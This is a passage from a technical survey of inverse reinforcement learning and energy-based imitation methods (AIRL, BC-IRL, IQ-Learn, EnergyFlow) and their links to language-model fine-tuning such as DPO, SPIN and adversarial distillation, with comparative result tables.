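| Task | Trajectory classifier | GAIL | AIRL, state and action | AIRL, state only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,238.6 | 1,089.3 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
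| HalfCheetah | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 1,839.8 | 891.9 | 1,811.2 |

Ho and Ermon suggested that learning a reward is an unnecessary step for a learner that only has to act. Here, learning a reward barely reduced performance, except that requiring it to depend only on the state halved the score on HalfCheetah.

Two details in the appendices of Fu and colleagues matter for repeating the result. A classifier trained only against the current policy can lose what it learned from earlier policies, which makes the final reward hard to optimise from scratch. To prevent this, they mixed in samples from the previous 20 rounds. In the control tasks, they also used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h. A reward this simple has less room to fit the details of the demonstrations.

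### When is transfer possible?

Several later researchers found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, and some blamed the decomposability condition. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed to replace it with a condition on a matrix P. Each entry of P is the probability of moving from one state to another, averaged over the expert's actions. With n states and I as the identity matrix, the condition is

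rank(P − I) = n − 1

It means that if a function of the state equals its own expected value one step later in every state, the function must be constant. Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL then recovers the reward up to a constant as γ approaches 1.

The condition does not guarantee this. It holds in Kim and colleagues' counterexample from the previous section, where every action leads to a uniformly random state and the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. All the states in that example are also linked, so decomposability is insufficient too when outcomes are random. Identifying the reward requires comparing where different actions lead, and averaging over actions removes that information.

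The rank condition is not necessary either. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state matrix to show that decomposability is too weak. The middle state leads to each of the three states with probability 1/3, and the agent can never leave the other two. The rank is 1 instead of 2. But suppose each state has three actions, and in the middle state each action leads with certainty to a different state. An expert who chooses these actions equally often must value all three states equally, which is only possible if their rewards are equal. The reward is then known up to a constant, even though the rank condition fails.

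*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) examines how often the rank condition holds when P is unknown. It treats each row of P as a random draw from all possible probability distributions. As the number of states grows, P − I then has exactly one singular value of zero and the others lie close to 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states give similar results, although wide barriers push more of the values away from 1. The random model assumes that the agent can jump from any state to almost any other, but in a maze it can only reach neighbouring positions. The result is therefore weak evidence about mazes, even apart from the problem with the condition itself.

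The experiments in the two papers are more useful than the theory. They compare two reinforcement-learning algorithms inside AIRL. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from runs of the current policy, while soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus. The experiments cover five transfers: three between mazes, one to the disabled ant and one to an ant with legs twice as long. When SAC trained a new policy on a reward learned with PPO, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm trained the new policy.

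But SAC imitated better in separate tests without transfer, where it learned faster and nearly matched the expert. As in guided cost learning's pouring task, imitating well did not reliably mean that the learned reward was good.

The cause is less certain. Zhang and colleagues first attributed the problem to SAC's entropy bonus, which in their derivation makes the reward depend partly on the old policy. But Fu and colleagues also trained with an entropy bonus, at full weight in the maze, and their reward transferred. The second paper attributes the problem to the variance of the importance weights that correct for old samples, but standard SAC does not use such weights. A simpler explanation, which Orsini and colleagues gave for poor imitation, is that this form of classifier does not suit old experience.

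### Rewards that fit only the demonstrations

The recovery theorem assumes an optimal f in every state. With a few demonstrations and a flexible network, the classifier can classify well by giving high reward near the demonstrated states and low reward everywhere else. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, found this pattern with AIRL in a task where a point has to reach the centre of a square. They gave AIRL four demonstrations, which together formed an X. The learned reward was high along the X and almost uniformly low elsewhere, so it gave little guidance to a point that started between the arms.

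Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. The method repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and improve it slightly with PPO, using the current reward.
2. Measure how far the improved policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states, as in behavioural cloning.
3. Differentiate this error through the policy update, and change the reward so that the next update brings the policy closer to the expert.

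The reward affects the update in every state that the policy visits, so training shapes it even in states that no demonstration covers. In the square, the learned reward was a smooth bowl with its best point at the centre. The table gives the final distance from the goal. For the last two columns, Szot and colleagues froze the reward and trained a new policy.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
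|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |

The test is needed because, in guided cost learning, the policy trained alongside the cost reached the goal exactly, but the finished cost could not be used to train a new policy, even from the original starting points. Exact maximum-entropy IRL also did worse than BC-IRL, so errors in estimating Z are not the whole explanation. The averages come from only three runs, and AIRL's 0.53 has a standard error of 0.78.

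AIRL failed partly because its new policy learned slowly. When trained for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy got within 0.08 of the goal, because the arms of the X meet there. A reward can therefore have its maximum in the right place and still be nearly useless to a learner with limited training.

The gap was also large for a simulated robot arm that had to reach varying targets. New policies trained on rewards learned from 100 demonstrations reached the original targets 100% of the time with BC-IRL and 96% with AIRL. When the targets came from a region almost three times as wide in each direction, the rates fell to 76% and 34%. GAIL's policy, used in the wider region without retraining, succeeded 37% of the time, so AIRL's reward had no advantage over a copied policy there.

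These tests change the starting points and targets, but not where actions lead. They therefore show a limit outside the theorem's scope and do not contradict Fu and colleagues' results with the moved wall. The two studies also represent the reward differently, which may matter, since Szot and colleagues used neural networks throughout. BC-IRL cannot use SAC, because it needs a learning algorithm that is differentiable with respect to the reward.

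### A test on Arctic shipping

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, learned rewards from records of 3,186 real voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into hexagonal cells about 7 km wide, and each action moved the ship to a neighbouring cell or kept it in place. They then froze each reward, trained a new PPO policy on it, and measured how often the policy reached the destinations of voyages by ships that were not in the training data.

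| Frozen reward | Voyages that reach the destination |
|---|---|
| AIRL's g, learned with the shaping term | 81% |
| GAIL's reward | 62% |
| Logit of an ordinary classifier | 59% |
| Linear maximum-causal-entropy reward | 18%, after a peak of 39% |
| Random moves | 9% |

The result supports AIRL's split between g and h, although each figure averages only three runs. The ordinary classifier's logit, which the paper also calls AIRL, has neither the split nor the policy's probability, so its similar performance to GAIL is unsurprising.

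The 62% for GAIL's reward shows that a classifier trained in practice can retain useful information when training stops before D reaches one half everywhere. The inputs describe the ship's position relative to its destination, so the classifier may have learned that real ships approach their destinations.

The linear reward failed differently, as the new policy gradually learned to linger in high-reward areas instead of finishing the voyage. But when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues computed complete routes directly from the rewards, the linear one gave the most realistic paths, which were on average within 46 km of the real ones, measured by the largest gap between them. The ordinary classifier's logit gave routes at least 12 times too long. A reward that suits one planning method can therefore fail with another, and reaching the destination is a lenient standard if detours aren't penalized.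 The test also kept the rules of movement fixed, so it shows transfer to new voyages but not to new dynamics.

### Learning from several environments

When the true reward may depend on actions, demonstrations from a second environment can resolve much of the ambiguity left by the first (see the previous section). In the corridor, an expert who mostly presses the right button before the swap and the left button after it must prefer the right end of the corridor, not the right button.

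Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general version of this. A reward learned from two experts in sufficiently different environments transfers to any transition probabilities. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes to the original transition probabilities. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the target environment is known in advance and recommends taking it into account while learning the reward.

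In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next, because demonstrations are hard to obtain. For each available environment, the method estimates how much the best policy would change in response to each possible change in the reward. It then picks the environment where the best policy is most sensitive to the reward changes about which earlier demonstrations gave the least information. They proved that the loss in the available environments shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, some error can remain no matter how much more data is collected from the available ones.

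The test used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations, and the table shows its worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. The ten training environments differed from each other either to a similar degree or unevenly.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, learner chooses the environment | 2.9 | 12.6 |
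| IRL, each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| GAIL's reward, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

With one environment, the learned reward did worse than copying the expert's actions. Using several environments mattered most when they differed evenly from one another, and choosing among them mattered more when some were nearly redundant. The rewards could depend on actions as well as states, so the comparison does not test AIRL's restriction to rewards that depend only on states, but it does show what can happen without that restriction or a second environment.

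In a further test with 100 small mazes, a learner that chose which maze to see next did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. Villin and colleagues assume that the expert's degree of randomness is known, and their environments are small enough to solve exactly, so how well the approach would work on a robot is still unknown.

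## Learning an energy from demonstrations without an adversarial policy

The classifier methods described so far train an energy against a policy that keeps changing. This can make training unstable, as it does for GAIL, and it requires many runs in the environment. Several other methods avoid this by fitting the energy to the demonstrations alone or by computing the policy directly from the energy. Depending on the method, the learned function is a log-density, a soft Q-function or a reward. An agent that maximises a log-density or a Q-function as if it were a reward may not behave like the expert.

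### Picking out the expert's action

Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, applied ranking NCE to actions. An ordinary cloned policy is a network that outputs an action. Theirs is an energy E(s,a), and the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy in its current state. For each demonstrated pair, training draws M random actions ã_j uniformly from the range of the demonstrated actions and minimises

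−log [ exp(−E(s,a)) / (exp(−E(s,a)) + Σ_j exp(−E(s,ã_j))) ]

*Conditional Energy-Based Models for Implicit Policies* (2022) explains that the denominator replaces Z(s), the integral over all actions. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, so its density cancels. At the optimum, −E(s,a) equals log π_E(a|s) plus an unknown constant for each state, so the energy is a negative conditional log-density, up to that constant, and not a reward.

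If some demonstrators pass a traffic island on the left and others on the right, a network trained on squared error steers for the average of the two. An energy can have a minimum on each side. Florence and colleagues proved that the minima of a continuous energy can represent sudden jumps and several correct answers for the same input, but their proof does not show that training will find such an energy.

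They compared the two kinds of policy on a real robot arm that pushed blocks, using only camera images as input. Each figure is an average over 60 trials, with partial credit on the last two tasks.

| Task | Energy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Push red block, then green | 85.0% | 35.0% |
| Push both blocks in either order | 88.3% | 55.0% |
| Insert a block with 1 mm tolerance | 83.3% | 6.7% |
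| Sort eight blocks by colour | 48.3% | 19.6% |

The results were less one-sided in simulation, where the energy did better on four of seven benchmark tasks with human demonstrations and squared error did better on the other three.

The main difficulty is that fewer random negatives are informative as the number of action dimensions grows. Suppose a negative is informative only if it lies within 10% of the range on either side of the expert's action in every dimension. If 256 random actions are drawn for each demonstrated action, about 51 qualify in one dimension. In five dimensions, only 0.08 qualify on average, or about one for every twelve demonstrated actions. In a test task with 2,000 demonstrations, the simplest version failed beyond five dimensions.

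Two variants worked reliably up to 16 dimensions. One trains a separate network for each dimension, which takes a lot of memory. The other improves the negatives with *Langevin sampling*, which moves random actions towards lower energy in small, noisy steps. On one benchmark task, the Langevin version took about five times as long to train and evaluate as an ordinary policy.

Langevin sampling also changes what the energy estimates, because the negatives are no longer uniform but the loss still omits their density n(a|s). As a result, −E approaches log π_E(a|s) − log n(a|s) plus a constant for each state. If the sampling were perfect, n would be the model's own distribution, and training would settle at energy differences half their correct size. In the three-route example, the energies would be 0, 0.35 and 0.90 instead of 0, 0.69 and 1.79. The best action would stay the same, but the energies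 would understate how strongly the expert prefers it.

To keep this version stable, Florence and colleagues also scaled each action dimension to between −1 and 1 and penalised the energy for slopes steeper than 1. If the limit held everywhere, a one-dimensional energy could vary by at most 2, and the least likely action would be at least 14% as likely as the most likely one. Such an energy can still be used to choose an action, but it can't represent an expert who almost never makes a certain movement.

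### Fitting the slope of the log-density

*Score matching* needs no negatives at all. The *score* of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to x, which for an energy-based model is −∇_x E(x), because log Z is the same for every x and its gradient is zero. If the model's score matches the data's score everywhere, the energy is correct up to a constant. The data's score is unknown, but the *denoising* form of the method gets round this by adding Gaussian noise of size σ to each data point x and minimising the average of

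‖−∇E(x̃) + (x̃ − x)/σ²‖²

where x̃ is the noisy point. The second term involves only the noise that the program itself added. Many clean points could have produced the same x̃, and the average direction back to them, divided by σ², is the score of the noisy data. The result is the energy of a slightly blurred density, and x must be continuous.

Dai and Du point out that the score describes the density only locally and is inaccurate where data are scarce. Suppose 90% of drivers pass the island on the left and 10% on the right, in two narrow bands one metre either side of the centre. Within each band, the slope of the log-density is practically the same as if the split were 50–50. The split affects the slope only near the middle, where nobody drives. Score matching can therefore fit the shape of each band without recovering that the left band is 2.2 units lower in energy.

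### A reward fitted once

Liu, He and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Based Imitation Learning*, used denoising score matching to fit an energy to the expert's state-action pairs. They then froze it and trained a policy by reinforcement learning with −E(s,a), up to a positive scale and a constant, as the reward. Here the energy is the negative log-density of the expert's occupancy measure, slightly blurred. It includes how often the expert visits each state as well as what the expert does there:

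−E(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log d_E(s) + constant

where d_E(s) is the frequency of visits to s. Liu and colleagues argue that maximising this reward plus the policy's entropy minimises the reverse KL divergence between the two occupancy measures. However, that divergence contains the entropy of the visited states as well as the entropy of the actions, and the usual entropy bonus covers only the actions. Without the missing term, the policy has too strong an incentive to stay in states that the expert visits often.

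One of their experiments may show this effect. They fitted an energy to points drawn along a desired path, but the agent tended to move back and forth near the start instead of following the path. They added a bonus for moving forwards to correct this.

The next table gives true rewards on simulated control tasks with four demonstrations each. AIRL is the adversarial method of the previous section.

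| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | AIRL | Fixed energy | Demonstrator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Sub-optimal | 300 | 287 | 472 | 1,515 |
| Hopper | Sub-optimal | 1,673 | 127 | 1,041 | 1,407 |
| Walker | Sub-optimal | 329 | 216 | 2,335 | 2,637 |
| Swimmer | Sub-optimal | 24 | −13 | 58 | 122 |
| Double pendulum | Sub-optimal | 327 | 77 | 8,988 | 6,129 |
| Lunar lander | Optimal | −86 | −66 | 238 | 255 |
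| Hopper | Optimal | 3,118 | 3,399 | 2,402 | 3,286 |
| Walker | Optimal | 4,093 | 3,987 | 3,027 | 4,807 |

The reversal on Walker probably has more than one cause. For sub-optimal demonstrations, Liu and colleagues report the final policy, and note that GAIL and AIRL sometimes did well earlier in training and then got worse. For optimal demonstrations they report the best checkpoint, which removes much of this disadvantage for GAIL and AIRL. The fixed energy is clearly steadier, but the table does not show that it is more accurate.

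In a one-dimensional task where the rewards could be plotted, the fixed energy followed the density of the expert's data, while GAIL's final reward had no recognisable pattern. AIRL's reward looked upside down, although its policy was good. The paper attributes this to the entropy term in AIRL's reward, and removing the term made the plotted reward more sensible. This agrees with the structure of AIRL's classifier, in which the learned f is meaningful but the logit, f − log π, should not be kept as the reward.

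A well-fitted energy can be nearly flat far from the demonstrations, which gives a new policy little indication of how to improve. Liu and colleagues found that a half-trained energy sometimes worked better because it was smoother.

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) address this problem with *noise-conditioned energy-based annealed rewards* (NEAR), which uses several noise levels. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 cm, a position one metre from the nearest demonstration is ten standard deviations away, and training practically never includes it. If the standard deviation is one metre, training often includes it. A high noise level gives a reward that covers positions far from the demonstrations but blurs details, while a low level gives a precise reward near them. NEAR moves between these levels as the policy learns. It also learns from observations, without the expert's actions.

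### Reading an energy from a diffusion policy

A *diffusion policy* is a diffusion model that generates actions instead of images, with the current state as an extra input. It learns the score of the expert's actions by denoising. Ji and colleagues observe that for a maximum-entropy expert this score is the slope of the soft Q-function, divided by λ:

∇_a log π_E(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a) / λ

An ordinary diffusion policy outputs the slope directly, so the preferences it implies can be inconsistent. Adding up its slopes around a loop of actions might imply that each action is better than the last, all the way back to the first. EnergyFlow instead uses a network with a single output, E(s,a), and computes the slope by differentiation, so the preferences are always consistent. The same network generates actions and, at a noise level close to zero, provides the energy −Q(s,a)/λ + k(s).

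The offset k(s) differs from the extra term in energy-based imitation learning. Liu and colleagues add noise to states and actions together, so the fit determines how the energy changes between states. EnergyFlow adds noise only to actions, so its loss leaves k(s) arbitrary.

For reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues therefore subtract the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state from an action's energy, then reverse the sign. The arbitrary offset cancels, and the result measures how much better the action is than a random one. In two simulated manipulation tasks, agents trained on this centred energy for 200,000 steps performed nearly as well as agents trained on an oracle's dense reward. Agents trained on the uncentred energy stopped improving early. Combining the centred energy with a reward for completing the task gave the best results, which suggests that the energy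 is useful for training but doesn't fully specify the goal.

According to the abstract, this reward outperforms adversarial IRL, but the main experiments on reward quality compare it only with sparse, dense and uncentred rewards. Ji and colleagues also prove that if the learned slope is wrong by at most η everywhere, the error in the preference between two actions is at most η times the distance between them. They consider this condition mild because neural networks are usually smooth, but a smooth network can still have the wrong slope, and η could be large far from the demonstrations.

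### One soft Q-function

The methods above ignore where actions lead while they fit the energy. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, include this information by learning a soft Q-function. Any Q(s,a) determines a soft value V(s) and a policy π_Q(a|s) through the soft Bellman recursion. Turned round, the recursion also gives the reward

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ 𝔼[V(s′)]

Maximum-entropy IRL normally searches for a reward and, for each candidate, the best policy. Once Q replaces the reward as the unknown, the best policy follows from a formula and the inner search disappears. What remains is to maximise over Q

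𝔼_demo[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ) 𝔼[V(s₀)]

where the squared term penalises large rewards. This corresponds to one choice of regulariser in Ho and Ermon's framework. The objective is concave in Q, so with a table of Q-values it has no false optima.

The last term equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′) along the expert's own journeys, because the intermediate values cancel. Substituting this gives the version that needs no environment, which minimises

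−𝔼_demo[log π_Q(a|s)] + 𝔼_demo[r(s,a)²]/(4α)

The first term is the behavioural-cloning loss, so the method adds only the penalty on rewards, which is the only part of the objective that depends on the next state. With a single demonstration, this offline version matched the expert on Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link pendulum, and came close on CartPole.

For harder tasks, Garg and colleagues let the learner act, and estimate V(s) − γV(s′) half from its own experience and half from the expert's. With continuous actions, computing V requires an integral, so they also train a policy to approximate π_Q. Training again alternates between updating Q and updating the policy, but the policy now has a known target, π_Q. The table shows true rewards after training with one demonstration.

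| Task | GAIL | Discriminator-actor-critic | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

On three Atari games with 20 demonstrations each, IQ-Learn reached or approached the expert's level, while GAIL was still close to random play after a million steps. Unlike the fixed energy, IQ-Learn came within 8% of the expert's score on every control task in its table. However, this version of IQ-Learn also uses the environment while it learns Q.

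Garg and colleagues recovered a reward on Hopper that had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. But they acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics of the original environment and are not straightforward to transfer. The corridor with swapped buttons shows how transfer can fail.

### One taxi driver, three learned rewards

These quantities differ even with perfect data. The driver from the section on ambiguity leaves the station with probability 0.8 and the airport with probability 0.5, and so spends 38% of the time at the station. The next table gives each method's target reward and the behaviour of a new driver who maximises it with γ = 0.9 and a full entropy bonus. For EnergyFlow, the average is over the two actions. The IQ-Learn results assume a weak penalty.

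| | Log-density (Liu and colleagues) | Centred energy (EnergyFlow) | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at the station | −2.56 | −0.69 | −1.01 |
| Drive to the airport | −1.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Wait at the airport | −1.18 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Drive to the station | −1.18 | 0 | 0.15 |
| New driver leaves the station | 85% | 77% | 80% |
| New driver waits at the airport | 58% | 46% | 50% |

Using the log-density as the reward makes the new driver spend too long at the airport, where the old driver was most often found. The centred energy makes the new driver spend too little time there, because the station offers a choice that earns a positive reward and the airport does not. Of these three rewards, only IQ-Learn's reproduces the old driver's choices. The myopic and return-fare rewards also reproduce them, and nothing the old driver did favours IQ-Learn's reward over those two. IQ-Learn selects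 its reward only because it has the smallest average squared value along the old driver's journeys.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

An adversarial method raises the energy of whatever its policy does wrong. Dai and Du show that score matching is equivalent to using negatives made by moving the data one extremely small step, so it cannot detect a region of low energy far from the data. If a fixed energy function wrongly assigns low energy to route D, through the pedestrian zone, a policy that finds D will keep using it, because no later update raises D's energy.

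The uniform negatives of implicit behavioural cloning cover unusual actions, but only in states the expert visited. Offline IQ-Learn also lacks data from other states. Its online version uses states the learner reaches, which may explain part of its advantage. Dai and Du add that more training does not shrink the gap left by hand-chosen negatives, and that a learned sampler can close it but requires the alternating game.

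Ji and colleagues tested the non-adversarial methods and two policies without an energy function on ten simulated manipulation tasks from two benchmarks. The figures are average success rates.

| Method | RoboMimic | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| EnergyFlow | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Diffusion policy | 91.2% | 90.7% |
| IQ-Learn | 69.8% | 68.9% |
| Recurrent network with a mixture of Gaussians | 69.0% | 68.1% |
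| NEAR | 66.5% | 63.6% |
| Energy-based imitation learning | 61.7% | 60.9% |
| Implicit behavioural cloning | 22.4% | 22.0% |

NEAR's small lead over energy-based imitation learning is consistent with the argument for using several noise levels, although the two methods also differ in other ways. Implicit behavioural cloning did far worse than in its original robot experiments. On one task it succeeded 10% of the time with 50 Langevin steps per action and never with 10, so the search for a low-energy action is probably part of the problem. Most of EnergyFlow's success comes from denoising, since a diffusion policy without an energy does almost as well. The table measures imitation, so it is better evidence that EnergyFlow can train a policy than that it can find out what the expert wants.

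## Language models trained against a classifier of demonstrations

A language model is a policy too. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its trajectory is a complete answer y to a prompt x. The demonstrations are answers written by people or a stronger model. Most developers use them for *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. SFT is behavioural cloning and has its usual weakness, which is that the model never trains on text it wrote itself.

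### Why text suits a structured discriminator

A structured discriminator requires the policy's probability for each trajectory. For a language model, this can be computed exactly, since log q(y|x) is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Appending a given token to a text also always produces the same new text, so an answer cannot turn out well or badly by chance, as the taxi driver's shortcut did at the level crossing. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) therefore treats a whole answer as a single action in a *contextual bandit*, a problem with one choice per prompt and no later states.

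The normalising constant is also easy to handle, because a language model's probabilities already sum to one for every prompt, so −log π(y|x) is an energy with Z = 1. A second copy of the model can serve as the learned density in the classifier, much as in the image experiments of Zheng and colleagues.

Models that reason before they answer are an exception. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) point out in *Escaping the Verifier* that the probability of such a model's final answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. That sum has too many terms to compute, and expert answers rarely come with the expert's reasoning.

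### Preference optimisation as ranking NCE

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a judge preferred. It starts from a common objective for tuning language models: maximise a reward r(x,y) minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model π_ref. The best policy for this objective is

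π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Dai and Du call this form a residual energy-based model, in which an energy (here −r/β) corrects a base distribution. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z(x). DPO also assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). Substituting the reward gives

P(y₁ preferred) = σ( β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

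Both answers have the same Z(x), so it cancels. With β = 1, this is the ranking NCE formula for two candidates, with π as the model and π_ref as the noise density.

Ranking NCE and DPO use the same formula, but "winner" and "loser" mean different things in each. In ranking NCE, the winner is a demonstration and the loser is a sample from the noise distribution, so the best log-ratio is log p − log π_ref. In DPO, both answers can come from the same model, and the log-ratio estimates the judge's reward.

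Suppose demonstrators give answers A, B and C to a prompt with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, training on demonstrations puts A's score 1.79 above C's. If the reference model already matches the demonstrators, the difference is zero. If a judge prefers A to C in 86% of comparisons, the difference implied by those comparisons is 1.79 with either reference model.

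Pairing demonstrations with the model's own samples shows where the model differs from the demonstrators, whereas preference data shows what the judge likes. Each of these pairs also treats the demonstration as the better answer, even when the model's answer was better.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, applied this comparison repeatedly. In each round of their method, SPIN, the current model p_t answers the prompts in the demonstration set. A new copy p_θ then trains to minimise the average of

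−log σ( λ log[p_θ(y|x)/p_t(y|x)] − λ log[p_θ(y′|x)/p_t(y′|x)] )

where y is the demonstration and y′ is the old model's answer. The implied reward is λ log(p_θ/p_t), the log-ratio of the new model to the old one. The new model then becomes the opponent for the next round. Goodfellow had proposed the same use of a fresh copy as noise, but with the ordinary NCE loss.

Chen and colleagues proved that, if the model is flexible enough, the best new model satisfies

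p_{t+1} ∝ p_t · (p/p_t)^{1/λ}

so the process stops once the model matches the demonstrations. It follows from the formula that each round multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds between any two answers by 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 1 the model reaches the demonstrators' frequencies in one round, and with λ = 2 the error halves each time. With λ = ½, a model that starts by giving A, B and C equally often would move to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, then back to equal frequencies, and so on forever. Real training stops well short of the optimum in each round, but the calculation supports Chen and colleagues' advice to increase λ as the model approaches the data.

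The experiments with self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) started from a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 of the same prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, and 2.66 points of that gain came in the first round. Further epochs of SFT on the full set added less than one point. By the second round, SPIN outperformed direct preference optimization (DPO) with about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4.

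This is good evidence that SPIN can extract more from the same demonstrations than SFT can, though it requires generating new answers each round. OpenAI's models produced the demonstration dialogues, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human, so the experiment shows a model learning to imitate a stronger one.

In one example, the original model was asked how commuters travel in Southampton and gave precise percentages that were probably invented. The demonstration answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and listed buses as historically the most popular choice. After one round of training, the model gave a similar answer without percentages.

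### Inverse reinforcement learning on a fixed set of texts

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted IQ-Learn, which needs neither a classifier nor new samples. Their loss for each demonstrated token is

−log π(a|s) + λ (log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′))²

where s′ is the text after adding token a. As before, the loss adds a penalty on large rewards to behavioural cloning, here SFT. The bracket is the implied reward divided by λ, with V rescaled in the same way.

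The model's raw scores for the possible next tokens serve as the soft Q-values, which determine V(s). Adding the same number to every score changes V but not the probabilities, so neither SFT nor an expert's choices can determine V. The penalty links each state's V to that of the next state in the demonstration.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 and PaLM 2 models of up to three billion parameters on summarising, translation and school mathematics. Their method matched or slightly beat SFT on the same data, and its answers were more varied. An update of their smallest model took 196 milliseconds, against 189 for SFT and 451 for GAIL, which has to generate text during training. GAIL needed to start from a model already trained with SFT when they used T5, and they found it very hard to stabilise on PaLM 2.

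Training the IQ-Learn model on its own text as well increased variety but hardly improved performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot delete a token has little chance to learn to recover from mistakes. The usual argument against behavioural cloning is therefore weaker for text than for driving, where a driver who misses a turning can often get back to the route.

They also checked whether the implied reward measures quality. For a version trained partly on its own text, they computed the rank correlation between each answer's total reward and its task score.

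| Task and measure | IQ-Learn reward | Reward computed from an SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with a reference | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Translation, overlap with a reference | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School mathematics, correct final answer | 0.17 | 0.04 |

The values in the SFT column are close to zero, as one would expect if V is arbitrary. The learned reward tracks wording much better than correctness. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute the low figure for mathematics to the measure, which depends only on the final number in the text.

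### Critics that train alongside the model

When the teacher is a commercial model that returns only text, a student cannot match its token probabilities. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, use an adversarial critic instead. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the critic is a copy of the student with a single output D(x,y). It is trained to minimise the average of −log σ(D(x,y) − D(x,y′)), where x is the prompt, y the teacher's answer and y′ the student's. The student receives D(x,y′) as its reward and learns by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

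GAD leaves the student's probability out of the classifier, although it is available, so it resembles GAIL more than a structured discriminator. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, proved that the best critic is

D(x,y) = log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + c(x)

where p is the teacher, q is whatever supplied the student answers, and c(x) is an arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose the teacher gives one type of answer 80% of the time and the student 20%, with a second type making up the rest. The critic scores the first type 2.77 higher. If half the student answers come from earlier versions that gave both types equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. The teacher has not changed, but the reward has.

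Ye and colleagues trained students on 200,000 prompts with answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o graded each student's answer against a reference answer, with a score of 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out prompts from the same source, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. GAD beat SFT for all five students on all four test sets. Skipping the initial round of SFT lowered a seven-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to student answers that were too easy to tell from the teacher's.

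Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with two students and three other judges. They also tested a version of GAD in which half of each critic batch comes from a pool of recent comparisons, while the student still learns only from fresh answers. The scores are averages over four test sets.

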